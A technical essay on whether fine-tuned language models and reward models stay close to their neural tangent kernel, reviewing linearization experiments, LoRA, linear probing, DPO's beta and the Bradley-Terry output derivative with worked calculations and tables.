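Accuracy is a coarse measure of linearization because it depends only on which class gets the highest output. A confidence set for rewards requires the fine-tuned model and its linearized version to agree on the size of reward margins, not just their signs. Suppose a fine-tuned reward model gives a margin of 3 and its linearized version gives 0.5. Both prefer the same response, so they are equally accurate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the first predicts that people choose that response 95 per cent of the time and the second predicts 62 per cent.

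The threshold for the kernel's movement is the most permissive of the three. The appendix describes the measure as the "average element-wise relative distance". Read literally, this is the average over the kernel matrix's entries of

|k_after − k_before| / |k_before|.

A value of 2.0 means that entries change, on average, by twice their original size, so every entry could nearly triple without exceeding the limit. In the earlier example of two near-identical responses A and B, the kernel value between them could go from 0.8 to −0.8, so that training on A would lower the reward of B. If the two diagonal entries stayed at 1, the average distance would be 1.0, well within the limit.

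The measured changes were often far from negligible. On SST-2 the distance was 0.39 with 16 examples per class and 0.66 with 64. The corresponding distances were 0.65 and 1.41 on MRPC, and 2.87 and 9.63 on TREC, which does not show kernel behaviour. But distance does not reliably separate tasks that show kernel behaviour from those that don't. With 64 examples per class, it was 0.75 on SNLI, where the kernel did badly, about the same as on SST-2. On MPQA, another task without kernel behaviour, it was only 0.44.

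Part of the problem is that one average mixes harmless changes with serious ones. If every entry doubled, the distance would be 1.0, but kernel regression would give the same predictions if its penalty were doubled too. Changes in the relative sizes of entries are more serious because they alter which inputs are similar under the kernel. Entries that start near zero can also inflate the average, because a small absolute change in them is a large relative one. This may explain why the TREC figure of 9.63 has a standard deviation of 13.36 across the five training sets.

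The count of eight is approximate. With 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent, MRPC met all the criteria in only two of five training sets and RTE in three. These results for individual training sets also do not support Malladi and colleagues' stronger statement that linearization and fixed features hold on every task the eNTK solves, which would mean that all 12 solved tasks show kernel behaviour. Their results are good evidence that fine-tuning can stay near its kernel on easy sentiment tasks, but much weaker evidence for a general rule.

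### Prompts and the tasks that fail

Fine-tuning on TREC, SNLI, MNLI, MPQA and QNLI (which asks whether a sentence answers a question) consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. Their theorem requires a task that resembles filling in a blank, and some of these prompts produce odd text. The TREC prompt puts a blank and a colon before the question, and the model fills in a word such as "Entity" or "Human". The SNLI and MNLI prompts join two sentences with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", and the result with "Maybe" is often ungrammatical. The QNLI prompt places "Yes" or "No" after questions that do not have a yes-or-no answer. The MPQA prompt adds "It was great" or "It was terrible" to phrases that are often only one or two words long.

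One experiment supports this explanation. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, Malladi and colleagues removed the words "It was" from the prompt, leaving only a blank after the review. Fine-tuning accuracy fell only from 89.0 to 88.1 per cent, but the kernel classifier's accuracy fell from 88.3 to 78.3 per cent. The data and label words were the same, so the kernel's accuracy probably fell because the prompt no longer formed a natural sentence. A result on TREC gives indirect support, because replacing the prompt with a new output head raised the kernel's accuracy with 64 examples per class from 77.8 to 81.9 per cent.

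The entailment results fit less well with the explanation that a good pretrained starting point is enough for the kernel to do well. The kernel did poorly on MNLI and SNLI, although the pretrained model was already right on 48.1 per cent of MNLI examples and 49.8 per cent of SNLI examples, far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three classes. On RTE and QNLI, the pretrained model was close to chance, but the kernel could sometimes match fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues say that these results point to a deeper mystery. They did not test alternative prompts on SNLI, MNLI or TREC, so their results do not show whether a better prompt would let the kernel match fine-tuning on those tasks.

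A reward model that compares the scores for "Yes" and "No" after the prompt "Is this response helpful?" could have the same problem. The prompt's wording may affect how well the kernel works while hardly changing the model's accuracy after fine-tuning, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

### New output heads

Most reward models use a scalar head rather than a prompt. The closest comparison is what Malladi and colleagues call standard fine-tuning, where they attach a new classification head, train it alone and then train the whole network. With 64 examples per class, they found that the gap between the network and its kernel reached 16 points on tasks where it was only about 3 with a prompt.

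| Task | Gap with 64 per class: prompt / new head | Gap with 512 per class: prompt / new head |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.5 / 7.9 | 1.0 / 5.5 |
| CR (product reviews) | 0.6 / 10.1 | −0.1 / 3.2 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 2.8 / 16.4 | 3.2 / 6.6 |
| QNLI | 5.5 / 11.0 | 5.8 / 12.6 |
| RTE | 2.4 / 3.6 | 2.1 / 15.2 |
| MNLI | 8.3 / 7.4 | 11.0 / 20.2 |

The 16-point figure comes from QQP and is unreliable, because the kernel's score there had a standard deviation of 19.3 points. But the pattern does not depend on that one task. With 512 examples per class, the average gap over the six sentence-pair tasks was 13.7 points with a new head and 6.7 with a prompt. These tasks are the most similar to reward modelling, since a reward model also judges one text in relation to another.

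By that point, the fine-tuned network did almost as well with a new head as with a prompt. On MNLI, it reached 77.8 per cent with a new head and 78.4 with a prompt, while the kernel classifier reached only 57.6 and 67.4. The 20-point gap between the network and the kernel with a new head is strong evidence that this form of fine-tuning did not follow the kernel on MNLI.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, examine the recipe of training the head first, known as linear probing. They write out the part of the eNTK that comes from training the language model as well as the head. For a scalar head with weights u and a bias, the whole kernel becomes

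k(a, b) = ⟨h(a), h(b)⟩ + 1 + uᵀJ(a)J(b)ᵀu,

where J(a) holds the derivatives of the hidden vector h(a) with respect to the language model's parameters. The 1 comes from the bias. Linear probing uses only the first two terms, which do not depend on u. The last term grows with the square of the head's length, ‖u‖.

The hidden vectors, by contrast, move by an amount proportional to ‖u‖ in a training step. Tomihari and Sato infer that a longer head can change the output a lot while the hidden vectors change little. On RTE, they found that the head grew longer throughout linear probing, full fine-tuning and LoRA training, and by far the most in linear probing. The cross-entropy loss causes this growth. Once most examples are on the right side of the boundary, a longer head lowers the loss further by making the model more confident. If the frozen features cannot separate the classes perfectly,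 errors remain and the head tends to keep growing.

A simple calculation adds a qualification. Take one training example, drop the bias, and suppose that ⟨h, h⟩ = 1 and that JJᵀ is the identity matrix. The movement of the hidden vector per unit of output change is then

‖u‖ / (1 + ‖u‖²).

This is 0.10 for a head of length 0.1, rises to 0.50 at length 1, and falls back to 0.10 at length 10. With a very short head, training mostly changes the head itself. Making the head longer reduces feature change only once the term from the language model dominates the kernel. In a real network, the turning point depends on the sizes of h and J.

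Tomihari and Sato give two further reasons why features change little after linear probing. The output derivative is smaller, and developers usually choose a lower learning rate. Their derivation assumes that one pass of training stays in the kernel regime. It explains why linear probing should reduce feature change but does not test whether the reduction is large enough for kernel behaviour. Experiments by Malladi and colleagues suggest that the reduction is often too small, since all their results with new heads began from linear probing.

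Tomihari and Sato found that the longer head can make the model's probabilities too extreme. They correct this with temperature scaling, which divides all the outputs by one constant. In a scalar-head reward model, the same correction would shrink every reward margin by the same factor and leave the ranking of responses unchanged.

### A penalty that keeps the model close

The penalty on distance from the pretrained weights is a more direct way to enforce kernel behaviour. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA and a variant of Adam. They varied the penalty's strength and measured the gap between the fine-tuned network's outputs and those of a linearized model. Their results for SST-2 include the following.

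| Penalty strength | Distance moved by the parameters | Output gap | KL divergence | Accuracy of the network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 92.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 0.56 | 93.0 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 0.48 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3 |

Accuracy was highest at a penalty strength of 0.5 and fell noticeably below its no-penalty level only at 50. The output gap rose under a weak penalty, fell below its original value only at strength 5, and was still 1.71 at strength 50. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the gap varied between 1.12 and 1.47 with no clear trend up to strength 10, then fell to 1.06 at 50. Each figure comes from a single snapshot of training, so some of the unevenness may be noise.

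The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, gives a better sense of scale. If the reported values are averages per example, 0.54 is about the divergence between a prediction of 96 or 97 per cent and one of 50 per cent. The value at the strongest penalty, 0.32, corresponds to predictions of 88 and 50 per cent. Individual examples will differ, but gaps of this size are too large to ignore when putting numerical limits on a reward.

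Between no penalty and the strongest penalty, the distance the parameters moved fell by a factor of 8.6. The error of a first-order expansion grows roughly with the square of that distance, so it should have fallen about 74-fold, but the measured gap fell by only 39 per cent. This is probably because Rahimi Afzal and colleagues define the gap relative to a linearized model with its own parameters, which can end up at different values from the network's. The sweep therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from curvature and how much from the two models ending at different parameters. The same definition also weakens their error bound. The linearized test of Malladi and colleagues avoids this problem by using the fine-tuned network's parameters in the expansion.

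The experiments also do not supply the constants in the error bounds. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' theorems depend on how the network's outputs and their gradients respond to changes in the parameters, but they estimated how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. They found that this sensitivity rose by less than 2 per cent within the range of their fine-tuning.

### Larger models and longer texts

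All the measurements above concern RoBERTa-base, which learns to fill in blanks. Current chatbots and most reward models build on decoders, which predict text from left to right. Malladi and colleagues say their theory covers decoders, but they ran no experiments on them. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned two small decoders, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, to see whether a property of the kernel at the start of training was related to final accuracy. They did not report the gap between either decoder and its linearized version.

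Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, cite earlier experiments to support the assumption that fine-tuning is close to linear, and use it to find better starting values for LoRA. They also measured how much the outputs of a LoRA-trained RoBERTa-base differ from those of the fully fine-tuned model on CoLA. This compares two trained networks, which could agree even if both had moved away from the kernel.

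These experiments therefore do not directly measure linearization at any common reward model size, from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The largest of these models is 560 times the size of RoBERTa-base. It would be unsafe to infer from the experiments that larger models follow their kernel more closely, or less closely. Wider models might need smaller changes to learn a task, which favours kernel behaviour, but developers also train them on harder tasks and with far more data. The experiments also cover only classification, not the generation of long answers, where small errors in the output for each token can add up over hundreds of tokens.

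One obstacle is the memory and computation the kernel requires. In 32-bit precision, the gradient for a single input takes half a gigabyte for RoBERTa-base and 280 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, and a kernel matrix compares these gradients for every pair of inputs. Checking linearization requires much less, because it needs only the inner product of each gradient with the change in the parameters. Software can compute this in roughly the time of a few ordinary evaluations of the model, without storing the gradient. A developer who keeps the weights from before and after fine-tuning could therefore compare a large reward model's actual and linearized margins for each response.

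## Feature learning: how the kernel changes during training

With a new output head, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base beat its own kernel by 20 points on MNLI, most likely because the network's gradients, and therefore its kernel, changed during training. Theorists call this feature learning, or the rich regime, in contrast to the lazy regime, where the kernel stays nearly fixed. A network that learns features can become a function that has a very large norm under the pretrained kernel or lies outside its RKHS altogether, and guarantees computed from that kernel are then largely uninformative about the network.

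### A network with two weights

Add an input x to the earlier two-parameter network, which gives f(x) = a·b·x. It has two layers, one weight in each and no non-linearity, and its kernel is

k(x, x′) = (a² + b²) · x · x′.

The model f(x) = abx is linear in x, but its kernel, (a² + b²)xx′, depends on the weights a and b. Suppose both weights start at s and training has to raise the slope ab by 1. Gradient descent with small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so the weights stay equal and a² + b² rises from 2s² to 2s² + 2.

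| Initial weights s | a² + b² before training | a² + b² after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 202 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2.02 |

The kernel grows by 1 per cent when the initial weights are large and about a hundredfold when they are small, although the network learns the same change in both cases.

LoRA also has this product form. In one dimension, its correction is b·a·x, with b = 0 at the start. If training raises the slope by 1, the kernel's factor grows from a² to √(a⁴ + 4), where a is the initial value, or from 1 to 2.24 when a = 1. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) splits each LoRA update into two linear parts, each from changing one matrix while the other is fixed, and a multiplicative part from changing both.

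With a single input coordinate, the kernel can only grow or shrink. Feature learning becomes useful when there are many coordinates, each with its own pair of weights. The kernel is then the sum of (a_i² + b_i²) x_i x_i′ over all coordinates. If only the first coordinate matters for the target and all weights start at 0.1, training raises a_1² + b_1² to about 2 and hardly changes the other factors. The trained kernel therefore barely distinguishes two inputs that differ only in irrelevant coordinates, although the initial kernel did.

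Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved a version of this network exactly. They added a second set of weights with the opposite sign so that the output starts at zero. When there are more coordinates than examples, many sets of slopes fit the data, and the initial scale determines which of them gradient descent finds. In the limit of large initial weights, it finds the slopes with the smallest sum of squares, as kernel regression does. In the limit of small initial weights, it finds the slopes with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the only training example is x = (2, 1) with target 2, the first rule gives slopes of (0.8, 0.4) and the second gives (1, 0). No kernel reproduces the second rule, because an RKHS norm comes from an inner product and a sum of absolute values does not.

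Moderately large initial weights are enough to reach the lazy limit, but a two-layer network may need exponentially small ones to get close to the sparse solution. With three or more layers, the weights don't have to be nearly as small. In experiments on deep non-linear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initial weights put a network right at the edge of the kernel regime.

### Width, learning rate and training time

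Two versions of one network show why infinite width does not always freeze features. Consider n hidden units and the output

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_n b_n) · x / √n,

with all weights of order 1. At a learning rate of order 1, a training step changes each weight by about 1/√n. The n small changes add up to a change of order 1 in the output, but no single unit changes noticeably. The kernel's factor is the average of a_i² + b_i², and it moves by only about 1/n.

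If the network's output is divided by the width n instead of √n, and the learning rate is multiplied by n, each weight changes by an amount of order 1 during training, and so does the output. The kernel therefore keeps changing however wide the network is. The maximal-update parametrization of Yang and Hu extends this scaling to deep networks. It sets each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that the features change as much as they can without the outputs diverging as the width grows.

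Large width alone does not make LoRA lazy either. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) examines whether, in the infinite-width limit, updates to both LoRA matrices still change a layer's output by an amount of order 1. With Adam, they do under the usual initialization, where A is random and B is zero, but not when the roles are reversed. Because B starts at zero in the usual case, A initially contributes nothing to the kernel, so the kernel must have changed if updates to A later matter as much as updates to B.

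The learning rate and optimizer can matter as much as the architecture. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (Wang, Engel and colleagues, 2023) trained a two-layer network with 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 synthetic examples and varied only the training method.

| Training | Eigenvalues after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Initial kernel, as a benchmark | fixed | 0.319 |
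| Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | unchanged in bulk | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 22 | one new large eigenvalue | 0.238 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.092 | a heavy tail of large eigenvalues | 0.211 |

Only the training runs that changed the kernel beat the kernel benchmark. For gradient descent on the first layer, the change in the kernel over any fixed number of steps provably vanishes as the width, the input dimension and the amount of data grow together. A kernel that looks fixed early in training can therefore still change later.

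Training on more data also moves a network further from its kernel. Each new example adds a constraint, so the smallest parameter change that fits all the examples can grow but never shrink. If the target lies in the kernel's RKHS and the data contain no noise, the linearized model's parameters never have to move further than the target's RKHS norm. Otherwise the distance can keep growing until the first-order expansion is no longer accurate. This may partly explain why the gap between RoBERTa and its kernel tended to widen with larger training sets.

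### How many examples a fixed kernel needs

Feature learning can greatly reduce the number of training examples a network needs. Suppose the inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates and the target depends on only r of them. According to Woodworth and colleagues, a network with very small initial weights then needs on the order of r log d examples, while the same network in the kernel regime needs on the order of d.

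Their comparison is with the network's own initial kernel, but for r = 1 a short counting argument covers every fixed kernel. By the representer theorem, a kernel method trained on N examples returns a combination of the N functions k(x₁, ·), …, k(x_N, ·). There are d possible targets, one for each coordinate, and they are uncorrelated with variance 1. A space spanned by N functions can capture at most N units of their total variance of d. Averaged over the d targets, the mean squared error is therefore at least

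1 − N/d,

whatever the kernel, the loss or the penalty. With d = 10,000, an average error of 0.1 takes at least 9,000 examples. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, so the network that learns features could manage with a few dozen if the constant in its bound is small. A comparison between two responses also adds only one function to the combination, so a reward model that follows a fixed kernel faces the same count.

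A fixed kernel needs many more examples for more complicated targets. There are about 50 million products of two different coordinates, also uncorrelated, and a fixed kernel would need at least 45 million examples to reach the same average error on them. The network of Woodworth and colleagues can't represent products, so their theorem gives no comparable figure. The kernel solution also needs more data to fill in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. For a d-by-d matrix of rank r, the rich solution needs roughly d^1.2 · r known entries and the kernel solution roughly d². For d = 1,000 and r = 1, that is about 4,000 entries against a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

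However, the lower bound is an average over targets. A kernel that already gives most of its weight to the coordinate a target depends on can learn that target from very few examples. How much this helps fine-tuning depends on how often pretraining produces such a kernel.

### Whether a kernel can transfer features

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, an online essay, argues that real networks are not kernel machines of the infinite-width kind, because they transfer far more between tasks than that limit allows. By its account, pretraining in the limit does not change what the hidden units compute. It changes only the function from which training on the next task starts. If two tasks both involve pictures of eyes, the first helps with the second only if eyes are related to the output in the same way in both. If the sign of the second target is flipped, pretraining on the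 first task does harm.

That is a good argument against a kernel computed at random weights. But the eNTK of a reward model is computed at the pretrained weights, so it inherits whatever features pretraining produced, provided that pretraining was not itself lazy. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that both the parameters and the hidden states of language models are far from their initial values after 5,000 training steps, which suggests that pretraining is not lazy. This also counts against the assumption of lazy pretraining in Sun and Raskutti's theorem.

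The discussion under the essay includes an example of such a kernel from Maddox and colleagues, who trained a network in the ordinary way and then used its tangent kernel to learn other tasks. The essay's author replied that this does not show transfer by the kernel, because ordinary training had learned the features. This objection does not apply to reward models, because pretraining is also ordinary training and the kernel is only needed afterwards.

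Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out how much a kernel inherits in the network with one pair of weights per coordinate. They pretrain it on one task, reset the output weights to a constant γ, and fine-tune it on another. From their formulas, the kernel's weight on coordinate i at the start of fine-tuning is proportional to

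m_i = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_i/c)²)) + γ²,

where β_i is the slope that the network learned in pretraining, c is the overall scale of the initial weights, and λ, between −1 and 1, is larger when more of that scale is in the first layer. In the lazy regime, a slope of z on coordinate i adds an amount proportional to z²/m_i to the squared norm. With c = 1 and λ = γ = 0, a coordinate that pretraining ignored has m = 4, and one with a pretrained slope of 10 has m = 22.1. Using the second coordinate in the new task costs about 5.5 times less. Since β_i enters only through its square, the discount is the same if the new task uses the feature with the opposite sign, which answers the example of the eyes.

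A fixed kernel cannot narrow its pretrained features any further. Suppose pretraining gave equal weight to 1,000 coordinates out of a much larger number, and the new task needs only ten of them. A kernel that favours these 1,000 avoids most of the difficulty, but because it weights them equally, it still needs on the order of 1,000 examples. A network that keeps learning features needs about 70 (10 log 1,000), up to a constant factor. Anguita and colleagues describe a general trade-off in fine-tuning between dependence on pretraining and feature learning, with an intermediate regime in which the network both reuses and refines its features. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers help a network reach this regime. They found that the same settings affected generalization in image classifiers and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but they did not test language models.

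### Linearized and full fine-tuning compared

On real tasks, the advantage of feature learning is larger when the task is harder. A commenter on the essay cites a study of networks trained from scratch, in which kernel regression with the initial eNTK did worse than ordinary training by 0.5 per cent on handwritten digits, 13 per cent on small photographs and 18 per cent on a subset of ImageNet. Making the networks much wider closed part of the gap.

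Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) found that full fine-tuning of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, was more accurate on individual tasks than linearized fine-tuning. The linearized models did better at task arithmetic, in which developers add the weight changes from several fine-tuned models to get one model that can do all their tasks. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that linearization makes such sums more predictable. Linearized training can therefore be worth using even when it makes models somewhat less accurate on individual tasks.

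For recent language models, the results depend heavily on the kind of training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compares each of several published models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to its first-order expansion around the model it was fine-tuned from, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights. Some of the models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and others by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers.

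| Starting model | Training | KL divergence from the linearized model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | supervised | 12.73 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | supervised, mathematics and code | 17.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.05 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | reinforcement learning, code | 0.13 |

The supervised figures are very poor. If they are averages per token in natural logarithms, the linearized models did worse than a model that gives equal probability to each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the Qwen vocabulary, which would have a divergence of at most 11.9. The figures for reinforcement learning look excellent, but they need a baseline because the table does not show how far each model moved. If a model has barely changed, any reasonable approximation will be close to it, including the untouched starting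 model. Nguyen and colleagues also computed kernels for 256 inputs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the kernel entries, while supervised fine-tuning changed many of them a lot.

Further experiments on that model suggest that staying in the lazy regime limits what it can learn. Rewards rose quickly when it was trained on easy mathematics problems but improved little when it was trained on hard ones. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more problems that the original model had never solved in 128 attempts. It also lost the ability to solve some easy ones, and the linearized approximation began to fail. This fits the theory that the pretrained kernel is poorly suited to learning what the model could not already do, although longer training changes more than the kernel.

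Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA to classify the sentiment of financial texts and tracked the cosine similarity between the current kernel matrix and the initial one. It stayed above 0.99, although the kernel changed in size. They proved that training under these conditions is equivalent to training with the initial kernel at a varying speed, plus an error. If the cosine is at least 1 − ε, the error is at most a fraction

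√(2ε)/(1 − ε)

of the initial kernel's norm times the length of the vector of output derivatives. At a cosine of 0.99 this fraction is 14 per cent.

An error of 14 per cent is small compared with the kernel's largest eigenvalues but can be much larger than its small ones. Language models' kernels tend to have very uneven eigenvalues. In experiments on RoBERTa-base, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. In one case, the ratio of the largest to the smallest was above 11,000 after they added a small constant to both.

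For reward models this matters a great deal, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between responses. Let two responses A and B each have a kernel value of 11 with themselves and 10.8 with each other. Suppose that training lowers the 10.8 to 9.2. The cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is 0.997, so by this measure the kernel has hardly turned. But a training step on the comparison of A with B changes their reward margin in proportion to

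k(A, A) − 2k(A, B) + k(B, B),

which has gone from 0.4 to 3.6. The large component that A and B share dominates the cosine and cancels out of the margin. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model follows its kernel should measure the kernel on differences between responses.

### Recomputing the kernel during training

Even if the kernel changes during training, the earlier formula for the fine-tuned output stays accurate for small steps of gradient descent, provided each term uses the kernel computed at the weights where that step begins. This version allows features to change and holds for any smooth network trained in small enough steps, including one that memorises random labels, so it places no limit on what the network can learn.

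The final kernel alone defines a proper RKHS, but one that depends on the labels. In the network with many coordinates and initial weights of 0.1, a function with slope 1 on the first coordinate has a norm of 7.1 under the initial kernel and 0.7 under the final one. The function seems ten times simpler because training has increased the weight on the coordinate it uses. Training would have done the same for any other coordinate that happened to fit the data.

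Suppose annotators decide ten comparisons by flipping a coin, and a model has 10,000 independent yes-or-no features on which the two responses in each pair differ. About ten of these features will match all ten coin flips by chance. If the model learns features during training, it can put its weight on the matching ones. The recomputed kernel will then fit the ten comparisons perfectly with a small norm, but its predictions on new comparisons will be right only half the time.

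Confidence sets fail here because they rely on label noise averaging out. If ε_i is the noise in the i-th label and the features φ are fixed in advance, the sum of ε_i φ(x_i) has mean zero and a predictable size. If training chose φ using the same labels, it favoured features that make this sum large. The new large eigenvalue that Wang, Engel and colleagues observed reflected a real pattern, since its eigenvector lined up with the function that had generated the labels. They could check this because they had written that function themselves, but with human preferences nobody has the true reward to compare against.

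A developer can avoid the problem by splitting the data, fine-tuning on one half of the comparisons, computing the kernel at the resulting weights, and running kernel regression on the other half. The usual guarantees then apply because the kernel is fixed before the second half's labels are used. The pretrained kernel meets this condition without a split, as long as the comparisons were not in the pretraining data. With the split, the guarantee is based on only half the comparisons, and it covers the kernel regression, not a network that continues to learn features. It also needs a new norm radius B, which must bound the difference between the true reward and the reward at the intermediate weights, measured in the new kernel's norm.

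## Whether training on preferences meets the conditions for kernel behaviour

The measurements so far come mostly from text classifiers, but the argument's second premise is that training on comparisons also follows the pretrained kernel. With comparisons, unlike class labels, the loss depends on two outputs of the same network, and each label records a choice on which people often disagree.

The first difference matters little for the kernel view. Sun and colleagues point out that theorems about logistic regression with deep networks do not carry over directly to Bradley-Terry reward models, because those theorems in effect allow a separate network for each response. The kernel view avoids this problem because the reward margin m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) is itself a function of the parameters, and its gradient is the difference between two gradients of r. If r follows its first-order expansion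 with fixed gradients, so does m, although an error that is small relative to r can be large relative to m.

### The output derivative of a comparison

The theorem for natural tasks requires the output derivative χ of the pretrained model to vanish as the network gets wider. Malladi and colleagues tested this condition on classification tasks. The values for reward models given here follow from their definition by the chain rule, not from a published experiment. With the margin m as the output, the slope of the loss −log σ(m) has size

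|χ| = 1 − σ(m),

which is the weight that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives for each comparison in the Bradley-Terry gradient. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.1 at a margin of 2.2.

A developer can therefore test a reward model before training it by computing its margin m on each held-out comparison and averaging 1 − σ(m). The full test from Malladi and colleagues compares two models that differ only in width, and a task passes if χ is smaller in the wider model on every example. Every natural task must pass, but a task that passes may not be natural.

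Disagreement between annotators puts a floor under this average. Suppose that a fraction p of annotators prefer one response and the model already predicts this correctly, so σ(m) = p. The average size of χ over the annotators' labels is then

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

or 0.375 when p = 0.75. A more confident model can lower the average to 0.25 but no further, and extra width does not help. The definition of a natural task covers every labelled example, including those where the annotator chose the less popular response, and on those a confident model has a χ close to 1. If the Bradley-Terry model holds with finite rewards, preference training is therefore never a natural task in the strict sense.

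Kernel behaviour may hold under a weaker condition. When σ(m) = p, the model already predicts how often people prefer each response, so the gradients from the two possible labels cancel on average and leave only noise. The published proof bounds χ at every step separately and does not use this cancellation. A proof based on averaged gradients might use it, and would need the pretrained model to predict preference rates rather than individual labels.

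### Where each kind of reward starts

| Reward | Margin before training | Size of χ before training | Effect of greater width |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scalar head | random | 0.5 on average | none |
| Log-odds after a judging prompt | depends on the pretrained model | 0.1 if the margin is 2.2 | may lower χ |
| Implicit reward (DPO) | exactly 0 | exactly 0.5 | none |

The judging prompt comes closest to a natural task. If a prompt shows both responses and asks which is better, and the pretrained model assigns the right answer a probability of 90 per cent, χ is 0.1. This prompt compares the responses without scoring either one. If the reward is instead the log-odds of "Yes" for each response separately, probabilities of 75 per cent for the chosen response and 25 per cent for the rejected one give log-odds of 1.1 and −1.1, so the margin is 2.2 and χ is again 0.1. But if the model assigns "Yes"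 a probability of 95 per cent for both responses, the margin is 0 and χ is 0.5, so it starts no closer to kernel behaviour than a model with a random head.

A new scalar head fails the condition, as it does in classification. If the head's weights u are as likely as −u, every margin is as likely as its opposite. The magnitudes of χ at opposite margins add up to 1, so the average magnitude is exactly one half. A developer who trains the head first should measure χ afterwards on held-out comparisons. A head with more weights than there are training comparisons can usually fit any labels, so a low χ on the training data is weak evidence about the pretrained features.

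The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the implicit reward starts at zero for every response. Sasaki and Sato (2026) note in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* that every margin is then zero. χ is therefore one half on every pair, however wide or capable the model is. The reference model may already give the chosen response a thousand times the probability of the rejected one, but this knowledge does not count towards the margin because DPO measures rewards relative to the reference. In classification, the same kind of pretrained knowledge makes a task natural.

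One could object that the margin is the wrong output to look at, and that the definition should apply to the network's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived this version. For each token of a response, the derivative with respect to the logits has size

β · (1 − σ(m)) · ‖π − e‖,

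where π is the vector of predicted probabilities and e has a 1 at the actual token and 0 elsewhere. This does not vanish with width either. At the first token where the two responses differ, the model sees the same context for both, so it can't give both tokens a probability above one half. At least one of the two vectors π − e then has an entry of size 0.5 or more. With β = 0.1, the corresponding derivative is at least 0.025 at the start of training, which is small only because β is small.

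The natural-task theorem therefore does not show that training is lazy with a new head or with DPO. Training could still be lazy for other reasons, for example if the network is nearly linear in its parameters or the developer stops early.

### Beta as the output scale

For DPO, β determines how far the model must move to learn a given reward. Let D(θ) be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The margin is

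m = β[D(θ) − D(θ₀)],

which has the same form as the rescaled, centred output in lazy training, with β in place of α. Lazy training needs a large scale. At β = 0.1, a reward margin of 1 requires D to change by 10, which means multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 22,000. This agrees with β's original role as a penalty on drift from the reference model.

The earlier two-weight network, f = w·u, shows the effect. Both weights start at 1, and training raises m = β(wu − 1) to 1.

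| β | wu after training | Growth of the kernel | Margin under the first-order expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 times | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 times | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 11 times | 0.46 |

The network learns the same margin each time, but at β = 0.1 its first-order expansion accounts for less than half of that margin. A language model can spread the change over far more parameters, so these figures do not apply to it, but the trend with β does. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) also expands the implicit reward to first order around the starting weights, and controls the approximation error in a neighbourhood of those weights. A small β makes training more likely to leave such a neighbourhood.

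A small β also shrinks the gradients, but this does not cancel the effect. Under gradient descent, smaller gradients shorten each step, so the model needs more steps or a higher learning rate to reach the same margin. With Adam, step length early in training hardly depends on β. If training stops while margins are still far below 1, the model may well be in the lazy regime, but only because it has learned little about the preferences.

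The scale needed for lazy training depends on the network. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) finds that, for deep networks, this scale grows exponentially with depth except in one range of initial weights. The result does not establish whether pretrained models train lazily, but it gives no reason to expect them to when β is below 1.

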